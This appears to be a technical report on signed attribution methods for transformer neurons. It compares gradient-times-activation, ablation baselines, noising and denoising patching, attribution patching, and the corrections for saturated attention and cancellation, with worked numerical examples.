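# Signed attribution methods for transformer circuits: gradients, relevance propagation, ablation and patching

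## What does a signed score on a neuron say?

Signed attribution methods score each part of a neural network by how strongly, and in which direction, it pushes a chosen output. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. This report covers their use on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. Even a small transformer has more than a hundred thousand internal units that could affect a single prediction, so researchers use the scores to pick out the few worth studying. This is often a first step towards finding a circuit, a small set of components that carries out some behaviour.

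There are two ways to score a unit. A researcher can intervene by overwriting the unit's value, running the model again and recording how the output changes, which requires a separate run for each unit. Or they can run the model once or twice and work backwards from the output to estimate the scores of all units at once. The second method takes little enough compute to cover every neuron in a large model, so it matters how far we can trust its estimates. That depends on what quantity they represent, which is determined by a few choices that papers sometimes leave to an appendix.

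### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and carries one such vector per token position through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), and both write by addition. As Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set it out:

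residual stream after a layer = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

An attention block consists of several attention heads. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions and copies a weighted mix of their contents to the current one. Heads therefore move information between positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one number per vocabulary item, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

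MLPs come in two designs, which Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write out side by side. With x for the vector that the MLP reads, the plain one computes

W_out · ReLU(W_in · x)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero (many models use GELU or Swish, smooth relatives of ReLU that dip slightly below zero). The gated design, common in recent models such as Llama and OLMo, has a second input matrix and multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate:

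W_out · (Swish(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_in · x))

Throughout, "neuron" means one coordinate of the hidden vector after the nonlinearity and the gate, which W_out then projects back down to the residual stream. Its value on a given token is its activation. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, its column of W_out, and adds that vector times its activation to the residual stream. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies Pythia-1b, an open model with 16 layers of 8,192 neurons each, or 131,072 neurons at every token position.

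Earlier work often scored the coordinates of the MLP's output instead, but these are arbitrary in a way that hidden activations are not. If we rotate the coordinate system of the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model computes the same thing as before, apart from details of the normalisation layers. Nothing in the architecture therefore gives coordinate 17 of an MLP output a special role. Inside the MLP, a rotation before the nonlinearity would change the result, because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden coordinate separately. Arora and colleagues call such a favoured set of coordinates a privileged basis, a term they take from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Arora and colleagues hypothesise that this is why circuits built from hidden activations came out about 100 times smaller than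 circuits built from MLP outputs. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that residual-stream coordinates do have special significance in practice. They provisionally attribute this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training, which rescales each dimension separately.

### Target, baseline and position

In its simplest form a score is a product:

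score = (a − b) × g

Here a is the neuron's activation on the prompt, b is a baseline activation, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the chosen output changes as the activation changes. Instead of computing the product, intervention methods measure the output directly with the activation set to a and to b. Both approaches require choosing an output, a baseline and a token position.

The sign of a neuron's score can depend on which output is chosen as the target, a single number m. If m is the logit of the right answer, "is", then a neuron that adds 1 to that logit and 2 to the logit of "are" scores +1, even though it makes "are" more likely relative to "is". The same neuron scores −1 if m is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". The log probability of "is" accounts for all the alternatives, because it equals the logit minus a term computed from all the logits. A neuron that raises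 every logit equally therefore scores zero on the log probability, but positive on the logit. The shared term cancels in a difference of two log probabilities, so the target Yao and colleagues use, the log of the ratio between the two verbs' probabilities, is equivalent to a logit difference.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, prefers the logit difference partly because it is nearly linear in the final residual stream. Taking the difference also cancels effects common to both answers. His example is the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the right answer is "Mary" and the target is the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit. Neurons that merely promote names raise both logits, so their effects cancel. Part of the target does not come from any neuron. In GPT-2 Small, a fixed bias favours "John" by about 1, against a total difference of about 3, and averaging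 over prompts with the names swapped cancels it. Arora and colleagues instead use the sum of the five highest logits when they trace how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions about state capitals. A positive score then means that the neuron raises the combined logits of the top candidates, but not necessarily that it favours the correct one.

The baseline can change the sign of a neuron's score. If a neuron has an activation of 1, a mean activation of 3 over some dataset, and a gradient of +2, then multiplying the gradient by the activation minus the baseline gives +2 with a baseline of zero and −4 with the mean as the baseline.

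Against a baseline of zero: (1 − 0) × 2 = +2

Against the dataset mean: (1 − 3) × 2 = −4

Both are right, because the neuron pushes the target up, but by less than it usually does. If the target is linear in this neuron, silencing the neuron would lower the target by 2, and restoring it to its average would raise the target by 4. In the linear case, two baselines give opposite signs exactly when the activation lies between them, so zero and average baselines are likely to disagree on neurons that fire weakly on a prompt and strongly elsewhere.

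A third common baseline is the neuron's value on a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the original in a single detail that changes the right answer ("The keys to the cabinet" instead of "The key to the cabinet"). A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, however much it adds to the residual stream. Nanda points out that this is deliberate, and that comparing prompts which differ only in who receives a bag cannot reveal how the model recognises that a name should come next.

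Yao and colleagues scored pythia-1b's neurons over 400 sentence pairs with two baselines, zero and the counterfactual value. The two rankings had the same top 50 in the same order and shared 944 of the top 1,024. This agreement supports their result, but it is weaker evidence that the choice of baseline matters little in general. Their pairs balance singular and plural subjects, and their target changes sign with the subject's number, so a neuron that fires equally on both will tend to get a positive score on half the sentences and a matching negative score on the other half. Averaging over the sentences therefore probably cancels much of what subtracting the counterfactual value would have removed, which can't happen with a single prompt.

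Token position is the easiest of the choices to forget. The same neuron computes a separate activation at every token, and Arora and colleagues treat each as a separate unit with its own score. In Llama 3.1 8B, on sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 of layer 19 has an average score of 0.151 at the subject noun and 0.091 at the last noun, just before the verb. Summing over positions would hide that the neuron acts in two places. Looking only at the last token is worse for early layers. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 100 web documents and, for each next-token prediction, found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the correct token's logit. In the first layer, that neuron was at an earlier token more than half the time. This cannot happen in the last layer, because no attention block remains to carry the neuron's output to the position where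 the prediction is made.

### Which way is positive

Here a positive score always means that the neuron raises the target relative to the baseline, and a negative score means that it lowers it. The order of subtraction is therefore original minus baseline, which Arora and colleagues also use. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the reverse order. It defines a component's contribution as the target after patching in the value from the other prompt, minus the target on the original prompt. If the target is 3 on the original prompt and 1 after patching, this formula gives 1 − 3 = −2 for a neuron that supports the answer, while the convention here gives +2. Converting between the two doesn't affect the paper's comparisons of estimated and measured effects, because both change sign. But a list of "top positive neurons" under the *RelP* convention would contain the neurons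 that lower the target most.

The meaning of a positive "patched minus unpatched" score depends on which prompt is being patched. Nanda also subtracts the unpatched run, but he starts from the counterfactual prompt and patches in the original value, so his positive scores mark neurons whose original value raises the target. The reader also has to check the order of the logits in the target, because swapping them reverses every score.

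The sign of the activation itself causes more confusion. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, but a gated neuron's can be strongly positive or strongly negative, because the second factor in its product can have either sign. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the final layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the word "again". On 67.7% of tokens, its gate is positive and its other factor is negative, so its activation is negative and it subtracts the "again" direction from the residual stream. If the target is the logit of "again" and the baseline is zero, the neuron's score on those tokens should also be negative.

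A neuron's activation and its attribution score can also have opposite signs. Arora and colleagues use labels such as "L23/N8079-", which stands for neuron 8079 in layer 23 with a negative activation. This neuron is part of the circuit they found for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and they included a neuron only if its score was positive and at least 0.5% of the target. Neuron 8079's activation and gradient are both negative, so their product is positive and the negative activation supports the answer. The minus in the label therefore doesn't mean that the neuron works against the answer. When Arora and colleagues rescaled this single activation by factors from 0 to 2, they could switch the model's first choice from the capital to the state in a majority of their 50 questions.

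The activation's sign still matters for interpretation, because a neuron's positive and negative activations may respond to quite different text. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives each neuron a description for each sign and uses the one that matches its activation on the prompt. This choice doesn't determine whether the neuron helps or hurts the target.

### A share of the output, or the effect of removal

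A score of +2 on a neuron can mean different things in different papers. It can mean that the neuron's share of the target is 2 units, or that the target would fall by 2 if the neuron were held at its baseline. Relevance propagation, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues build their method on, starts from the first meaning. It passes the output backwards and redistributes it among components, ideally keeping the total unchanged. Ablation and patching measure the second by overwriting an activation and rerunning the model.

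If the target is a plain weighted sum of activations and the baseline is zero, a neuron's share of the target equals its removal effect, because removing the neuron removes exactly its term from the sum. The two differ once neurons interact. For example, if the target is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, setting either to zero reduces the product from 6 to 0. Each neuron therefore has a removal effect of +6, and the effects add up to twice the target, whereas the shares must add up to 6, perhaps as 3 and 3. When neurons are redundant, the removal effects can instead add up to less than the target. If the target is the larger of two activations that both equal 1, removing either one changes nothing, so both removal effects are zero, but the shares must still add up to 1.

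Shares can also be negative, unlike shares of a bill. Yao and colleagues found neurons near the end of pythia-1b that oppose the grammatically correct verb while others promote it. The supporting neurons' shares then add up to more than the whole.

The removal claim is easier to test than a split into shares of 3 and 3, because a single rerun can refute it, whereas the split depends on a rule that somebody chose. The result of a replacement test also depends on its direction. Putting the counterfactual value into the original run tests whether a neuron matters there. Putting the original value into the counterfactual run tests whether the neuron is enough to restore the original answer, which Nanda considers much stronger evidence. Activation times gradient with a zero baseline can be read either as a share or as an estimate of the effect of removal. Yao and colleagues describe it as an estimate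 of a neuron's contribution on the prompt, and say that only the version with a counterfactual baseline estimates the effect of replacement.

A neuron's score also depends on which paths through the model are counted. Its total effect is its influence on the target through all paths, including those through later neurons that respond to its output. Its direct effect is its influence through the paths that skip specified later components.

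Yao and colleagues score direct effects in this sense, blocking the paths through other MLPs while leaving attention and the residual stream open. They consider both direct and total scores biased. Direct scores are too low for a neuron that works through later MLPs, while total scores can count the same effect for both that neuron and the later one that passes it on. When they computed both for pythia-1b, the rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024.

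## What do ablation and patching measure?

A researcher who ablates or patches a neuron compares two runs on the same prompt, one unchanged and one with the neuron's activation at a chosen token set to a replacement value b.

effect = m(untouched run) − m(run with the activation set to b)

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) subtracts in the opposite order, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues do. The formula gives the total effect because later parts of the model respond to the change. Isolating a direct effect takes an extra step, described below.

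The formula is exact, but it does not specify b. In ablation, b is a value meant to carry no information about the prompt, while in activation patching it comes from a run on another prompt.

### The replacement value

| Replacement value | Question that the effect answers |
|---|---|
| Zero | What if the neuron wrote nothing to the residual stream? |
| Mean over a dataset | What if the neuron did what it does on average? |
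| Value on a random prompt (resample ablation) | What if the neuron responded to some other text? |
| Value on a counterfactual prompt | What if the neuron responded as if one detail were different? |
| Least damaging constant (optimal ablation) | How well could the model do if this neuron carried no information about the prompt? |

Replacing an activation with zero requires no dataset or second prompt, and Marks and colleagues fall back on it when they have only one prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, object that zero has no special meaning for the model, and they consider the mean slightly more principled. Their objection is weaker for ReLU neurons than for larger components. A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero whenever its input is negative, so later layers often receive that value during training, but they have probably never received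 all zeros from a whole MLP block.

For a single neuron, the mean can be a less realistic replacement value than zero. A neuron that is 0 on half of the prompts and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5, which never occurs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that both zeros and means take the model too far from activations it could produce. The alternative is to copy the value from another input.

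A copied value is one the neuron takes on real inputs, but it may conflict with the other activations in the run. Suppose a neuron that marks plural subjects receives its value from a random plural sentence, while all the other neurons still mark the subject as singular. Later layers then get contradictory information, and the output may change for that reason alone. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information that the component carried. We want to measure deletion. A counterfactual prompt keeps spoofing low because it shares most of its tokens with the original, but for the same reason its value may still carry useful information about the original prompt.

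Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's attempt to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. It replaces the activation with whichever constant disturbs the model least over a dataset:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the activation set to a, untouched model)

Here L measures how far the altered predictions lie from the original ones. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than a*. Zero and the mean are constants, and a randomly drawn value does the average damage of many constants, which cannot be less than that of the best one. If zero ablation does more damage than a*, the excess cannot come from lost information, and Li and Janson attribute all of it to spoofing. They have no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does the same with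 up to 1,000 steps, and stops early if the loss on held-out data has not improved for 150 steps.

The excess was large. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small one at a time on prompts like Nanda's sentence about John, Mary and the bag. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 88.9% of the damage under counterfactual patching, 33.0% of that under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. The methods also ranked the components differently. The rank correlation with counterfactual patching was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

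However, these results show only the size of the damage, because L counts any departure from the original predictions. A head that supports the right answer and a head that opposes it both come out as important. A researcher who wants signed scores can use a* as b in the formula at the start of this section. If the replacement value is the mean, the best constant or the activation on a counterfactual prompt, a neuron whose activation never varies across the dataset has an effect of zero, whereas zero ablation would register it.

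The choice of counterfactual prompt determines which components patching finds and which it misses. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds those that represent the language of the prompt, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" finds those that determine which fact the model recalls.

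### Noising and denoising

The two directions of patching have names. Putting the counterfactual value into the original run is noising, and putting the original value into the counterfactual run is denoising. We can write both as the same difference, so that positive scores still mark neurons that support the target:

effect = m(with the neuron's original value) − m(with its counterfactual value)

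In noising, everything the neuron doesn't influence keeps its original value, while in denoising it keeps its counterfactual value. Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to show that this difference alone can decide whether a component appears to matter. In both cases, neurons A and B are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. The target is "A and B" in one case and "A or B" in the other.

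| | Target is A AND B | Target is A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Original run (A = 1, B = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual run (A = 0, B = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Noising A (A = 0, B = 1) | 0, so the effect is 1 | 1, so the effect is 0 |
| Denoising A (A = 1, B = 0) | 0, so the effect is 0 | 1, so the effect is 1 |

B behaves the same way. Noising finds both inputs of the AND and neither input of the OR, while denoising does the reverse. In real transformers, a head that relies on the output of an earlier head behaves like an AND, and a pair of redundant heads behaves like an OR.

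Using both noising and denoising helps, but a neuron can matter even if neither has an effect. If the target is "(A and B) or (C and D)", noising A has no effect because C and D still hold, and denoising A has no effect because B is still missing.

Denoising also tends to credit late components with computation done earlier. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer reads the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its original activation already contains the result of everything before it. This qualifies Nanda's view that restoring an answer is much stronger evidence than breaking it. A successful restoration shows that the neuron's value contains the information needed for the answer, but the interesting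 computation may have happened in earlier components.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching cannot distinguish a neuron that acts on the output itself from one that acts through a later component. Path patching can, because it lets a change reach only one chosen receiver. The residual stream is a sum, so the receiver's input contains the neuron's contribution as a separate term, its activation times its output vector. The researcher changes that term for the receiver and leaves the input of every other component alone:

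input to the receiver = original residual stream − (a − b) × the neuron's output vector

For the direct effect on a logit, the receiver is the final step that turns the residual stream into logits. Suppose that neuron A directly adds 2 to the target logit, and that a later neuron B subtracts 1.5 in response. Ordinary patching gives A an effect of 0.5, whereas path patching to the output gives 2. If A instead added nothing directly and B added 0.5 in response to A, ordinary patching would again give 0.5, but the direct effect would be 0.

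A direct effect depends on what the researcher holds fixed. If Yao and colleagues had frozen attention as well as the other MLPs, every neuron at an earlier token would have had a direct effect of zero.

### How far the results depend on the set-up

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) is the most systematic test of these choices. It compares two ways of corrupting the prompt when patching in the denoising direction. One adds random noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. The other replaces the key tokens with similar ones, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

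Noise can produce a more or less pronounced peak than swapped tokens. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, restoring groups of neighbouring MLP layers produced a peak in the middle layers that was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped tokens. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, another open model, swapped tokens gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four.

Noise can also reverse the sign of a head's measured effect. Earlier work had established that head 10 in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small helps with the John-and-Mary task by detecting that a name occurs twice. Zhang and Nanda found a negative effect for this head when they added noise to the second "John", but not when they swapped tokens. They suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism they are trying to measure. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the answer to the output place an average of 0.58 of their attention on the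 correct name. Swapping tokens preserves this pattern with the names exchanged, but noise splits the attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention fully recovered the answer with swapped tokens, to a logit difference of 1.04, but with noise the logit difference reached only 0.49.

The choice of which token to change matters as much. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they missed at least two of the three main heads that copy the right name. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, they found all three in five out of six combinations of corruption and target. They found heads that carry the identity of the repeated name to the last token only when they changed the second "John", which revealed two or three of the four. Both lists are valid because the two set-ups trace different information.

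The choice of target matters especially in signed attribution because some targets make negative effects hard to detect. GPT-2 Small has two heads that make the right answer less likely in the John-and-Mary task. After the token swap, the right name's probability is only about 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than that. One of the two heads scored −0.022, which was less than two standard deviations from the mean, Zhang and Nanda's threshold for detection. When they replaced all the names, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they detected neither head. They detected both when they used the logit difference as the target.

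One of their results on a different task is more awkward, because the sign of a head's effect changes with the target. GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. Under noise, head 1 in layer 6 is among the heads that lower the difference between the logits of valid and invalid years, but also among those that raise the total probability of the valid years. The model, prompts and patch are the same in both cases.

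Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference, since the same boost of 2 to a logit may add 1 or 40 percentage points to a probability, depending on the starting probability. They warn that the logit difference can give a false positive in denoising. The model starts out confident in the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model brings the logits closer together and looks like support for the right answer. Checking the two logits separately reveals the error. The KL divergence, another popular target, compares the full output distribution with the original. It penalises changes in both directions, so it is useful for judging a whole circuit but can't determine a neuron's sign.

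### Zero against mean on circuits of neurons

Li and Janson found the gap between zero and mean ablation in heads and MLP blocks of one small model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the two methods for neurons as well, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and on six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they used fast attribution scores to select the top 10% of units, then kept the units selected on at least half of the prompts. They ablated each task's whole set at once and measured how much accuracy fell on that task and on the others. For mean ablation, they averaged activations over counterfactual prompts for the task they were testing, separately for each token position.

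For heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.86 for neurons selected by integrated gradients and 0.80 for those selected by RelP. Keeping only neurons that recurred on at least 75% or 85% of prompts raised it to between 0.91 and 0.98. The two ablation methods disagreed most on the RelP neurons in the two Llama models. After subtracting the loss from removing random neurons, the accuracy loss from removing these neurons was 49% and 48% of the original accuracy under zero ablation, but 36% and 39% under mean ablation.

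Their conclusions about circuits hold under either method, but the evidence isn't enough to support a ranking of individual neurons. Each ablation removed hundreds or thousands of neurons together. Much of the correlation probably reflects the difference between ablating a task's own neurons and ablating another task's, and that difference is large under either method. Accuracy also changes only when the model's top choice changes. Two methods could agree on all of this and still order the neurons within a set differently, or give some of them opposite signs.

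### Is intervention the ground truth?

Researchers often treat intervention results as the ground truth for checking faster estimates. If setting a neuron to zero on a given prompt lowers the target from 3 to 1, the drop of 2 is the exact effect of that intervention. But the result depends on the replacement value, the direction and the prompt, so a neuron has no single effect that more careful interventions would reveal.

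The effects of single interventions also need not add up to the effect of making them together, as the earlier examples of a product and a maximum showed. When Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. Those figures measure effects on probability, which need not add up even if the effects on the logits do. But across their other combinations of target, corruption and window size, the joint peak was still typically at least 20% higher than the sum. They suggest that the layers may perform some computation together, or that restoring several at once keeps corrupted information from passing between them. Backup components partly take over when a researcher disables another component, so the effect of disabling that component alone is smaller than its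 normal contribution.

The choice of replacement value can change whether a circuit looks good or poor. Researchers had worked out the John-and-Mary circuit largely by hand, and Li and Janson searched for better ones. The hand-made circuit looks nearly as good as possible under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. It looks poor under the other replacement values, where they found smaller circuits with losses 84–85% lower.

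A fair test of a fast estimate therefore compares it with the intervention it is meant to predict. An estimate with a zero baseline should match zero ablation on the same prompt and target. If it disagrees with a denoising experiment, the estimate may be inaccurate, or both numbers may be correct because they measure the effects of different interventions.

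## How do gradients estimate the effect of a patch?

Patching every neuron one at a time is too slow for all but the smallest models. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 neurons at each token position. Each neuron at each position needs its own forward pass (an ordinary run of the model), so a 100-token prompt would take almost 46 million passes. For Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt.

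Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes record every neuron's activation on the original prompt and on the counterfactual prompt. The backward pass uses backpropagation, the same algorithm developers use in training, to compute the target's gradient with respect to every activation. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four. For the 100-token prompt in Llama, patching would take more than 11 million times as much compute. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to score every MLP neuron in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks.

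### From a patch to a product

Suppose we change one neuron's activation and let the rest of the model respond. The target is then a function of that one number, m(x), and patching compares its value at the original activation a with its value at the replacement b. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve m(x) with the straight line that touches it at a:

m(b) ≈ m(a) + (b − a) × g

Here g is the slope at a, which is the gradient from the backward pass. Rearranging gives the effect of the patch:

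effect = m(a) − m(b) ≈ (a − b) × g

The estimate is the product from the first section, the gradient times the change in activation. It estimates the total effect, because the gradient adds up the neuron's influence along every path to the target. If the target is linear in the activation, the estimate is exact. Otherwise, the largest error usually comes from the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, half the curvature times (a − b)². Doubling the change in activation therefore roughly quadruples the error.

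With a baseline of zero, the formula becomes

effect of zero ablation ≈ a × g

Gradient times activation needs no counterfactual prompt, so one forward and one backward pass are enough. Nanda applies the same formula to attention weights and finds many of the important heads in the John-and-Mary task. He warns that it also picks up heads that help the model recognise that a name should come next, since there is no counterfactual prompt to cancel their contribution. Under gradient times activation, a neuron with an activation of zero always scores zero, but if its counterfactual activation is 2, attribution patching gives it a score of −2 × g, where g is the gradient.

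The gradient has to come from the run that the patch would alter. Kramár and colleagues estimate the effect of noising, so they take the gradient from the original run, while Nanda estimates the effect of denoising and takes it from the counterfactual run. The logic gates from the previous section show how much this matters. If we write "A and B" as A × B, and "A or B" as A + B − A × B, the gradient with respect to A is B for the first gate and 1 − B for the second.

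| | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for A on the original run (B = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient for A on the counterfactual run (B = 0) | 0 | 1 |

Since A changes by 1, these are also the estimated effects. They match the noising and denoising results exactly because each formula is linear in A while B stays fixed. A gradient from the wrong run would accurately estimate the effect in a different experiment.

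The estimates add up within a layer, so the score of an MLP block's output is the sum of its neurons' scores, but they do not add up across layers, because the score of a neuron in layer 7 already includes its effect through layer 8. Nanda also gives a version for single paths, which estimates how much a neuron affects the target through one later component. It replaces g with the dot product of the neuron's output vector and the gradient at that component's input. This makes it practical to score the connections between large numbers of components, which path patching would have to test one by one.

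Measuring a neuron after its nonlinearity, as we do here, also helps the estimate. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is −1 on the original prompt and 2 on the counterfactual. The slope of ReLU at −1 is zero, so an estimate based on the neuron's input would be zero. The activation goes from 0 to 2, so the estimate based on it is (0 − 2) × g. Kramár and colleagues use the activation for this reason, although the choice makes no difference to real patching.

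### Large changes and normalisation

The gradient's linear approximation is poor when a patch changes a large part of the residual stream. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, attribution patching worked badly for the residual stream as a whole and for the output of the first MLP block, but well for the other MLP blocks and for attention heads.

Much of the trouble with the residual stream comes from normalisation. Before a block reads the residual stream, a normalisation layer rescales the vector to a standard length. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, and a patch changes it from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both vectors already have length 1, so normalisation leaves them unchanged. Slightly lengthening or shortening (1, 0) makes no difference after normalisation, so the gradient in that direction is zero. The straight-line estimate of the patched result is therefore (1, 1), which adds the new component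 without removing any of the old one. Nanda had expected the method to work almost perfectly on the residual stream near the final layer, where little computation remains, but normalisation prevented this.

A single neuron usually changes only a small part of the stream, and in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions its output vector is likely to be nearly at right angles to the rest. Normalisation then acts almost like division by a constant. Treating the divisor as a constant in the backward pass would fix the two-number example, but a geometric analysis by Kramár and colleagues suggests that this mostly makes the estimates for small patches less accurate.

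Nanda guesses that GPT-2 Small uses the first MLP block's output as an extended version of the token's embedding. Because there are only about 50,000 possible tokens, training would have done little to make the model behave smoothly at points between "John" and "Mary", so the slope at one would be a poor guide to the model's behavior at the other. This explanation concerns the output of the whole block, and patching one neuron in that block makes a much smaller change.

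### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues searched for false negatives, components that matter under real patching but receive a low estimate. They worry less about false positives because a researcher will discover those by patching the components at the top of the list, while nobody will patch a neuron near the bottom. They found two kinds of false negative. The first comes from saturation, where a function is almost flat around the original value but not around the replacement.

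Softmax in an attention head saturates easily. If a head chooses between two tokens, and the raw score of the other token is 0, then the weight on the first token depends on its own raw score s:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose that s is 6 on the original prompt and that a patch lowers it to −2.

Weight before the patch: 0.998

Weight after the patch: 0.119

Actual change: −0.878

The slope of this function is w × (1 − w), which is about 0.00247 at s = 6. Multiplying by the change in s gives the estimate:

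Estimated change: 0.00247 × (−8) = −0.020

The sign is right, but the estimate is more than 40 times too small. Ranking heads by this estimate would put this one below many that matter less.

The problem is much smaller for the opposite patch, from −2 to 6. The slope at −2 is 0.105, so the estimated change is +0.840, and the actual change is +0.878. The estimate can also be too large. The slope at s = 0 is 0.25, so the estimated change for a rise of 8 is +2, but the weight starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1.

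Kramár and colleagues repair the estimate by computing the softmax step exactly and using the gradient only for what follows. They combine the patched query or key with the other values from the original run, compute the new attention weights, and multiply the change in weights by the gradient with respect to the weights. If moving all of the head's attention to the first token adds 5 to the target, the repaired estimate for the patch from 6 to −2 is 5 × 0.878 = 4.39, while the plain estimate is 0.10. Repairing the estimates for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

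However, this corrects only the scores of the queries and keys themselves. An MLP neuron in an earlier layer that acts through the same head is still scored with the nearly flat gradient. The same problem can occur when a neuron acts through a later MLP neuron. Suppose the later one is a ReLU neuron with an input of −1, and patching the earlier neuron raises this input to 2. The later neuron switches on, but its slope at −1 is zero, so the estimate for this path is zero. Kramár and colleagues describe a similar correction for individual paths, which estimates the later neuron's input and recomputes its activation, but this correction does not change the earlier neuron's overall score.

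### Cancellation and GradDrop

The other kind of false negative occurs when a neuron's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. A small error in estimating either one can then be larger than the net effect. For example, if a neuron adds 2 to the target directly and later layers respond by subtracting 1.8, the net effect is only 0.2.

| | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total |
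|---|---|---|---|
| Real patching | 2 | −1.80 | +0.20 |
| Estimate with a 10% error in the indirect effect | 2 | −1.98 | +0.02 |
| Estimate with a 15% error in the indirect effect | 2 | −2.07 | −0.07 |

An error of 10% makes the neuron seem a tenth as important as it is, and an error of 15% gives it the wrong sign. Kramár and colleagues discuss only the underestimated importance, but both problems distort a signed ranking.

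Nanda describes a related case in GPT-2 Small, where backup heads take over from a disabled head by shifting their attention. The changes inside the backup heads cancel over the full patch but not over the small step that a gradient measures. A backup head may therefore appear important in the estimate, possibly with the wrong sign. Nanda considers this partly an advantage, since it reveals redundant components that real patching would miss.

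GradDrop, the repair for cancellation, repeats the backward pass once for every layer. Each time, it blocks the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream, which removes every indirect effect that passes through that layer. If s₁ is the estimate with layer 1 blocked, s₂ the estimate with layer 2 blocked, and so on up to the last layer L, then

GradDrop score = (|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |s_L|) / (L − 1)

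The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the neuron's own layer always gives zero. Suppose that the neuron in the 10% row is in layer 1 of a five-layer model, and that layer 3 causes the whole indirect effect. Blocking layer 3 gives 2, and blocking layer 2, 4 or 5 gives 0.02 each, so the score is 2.06 / 4 = 0.515. This is higher than the real effect of 0.20, but the neuron no longer ranks near the bottom of the list.

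GradDrop cannot produce a signed ranking because its formula takes absolute values. Kramár and colleagues do not need the sign, since they define a component's contribution as a magnitude.

Without the absolute values, the average can have a different sign from the total effect, because it gives full weight to the direct effect but less weight to a path the more later layers it passes through. In the example, a path through one later layer has a weight of 3/4, because one of the four relevant passes blocks it. If the direct effect were 2 and the indirect effect −2.2, the total would be −0.2, but the average would be 2 − 0.75 × 2.2 = +0.35. The sign therefore has to come from actually patching the neurons that GradDrop finds.

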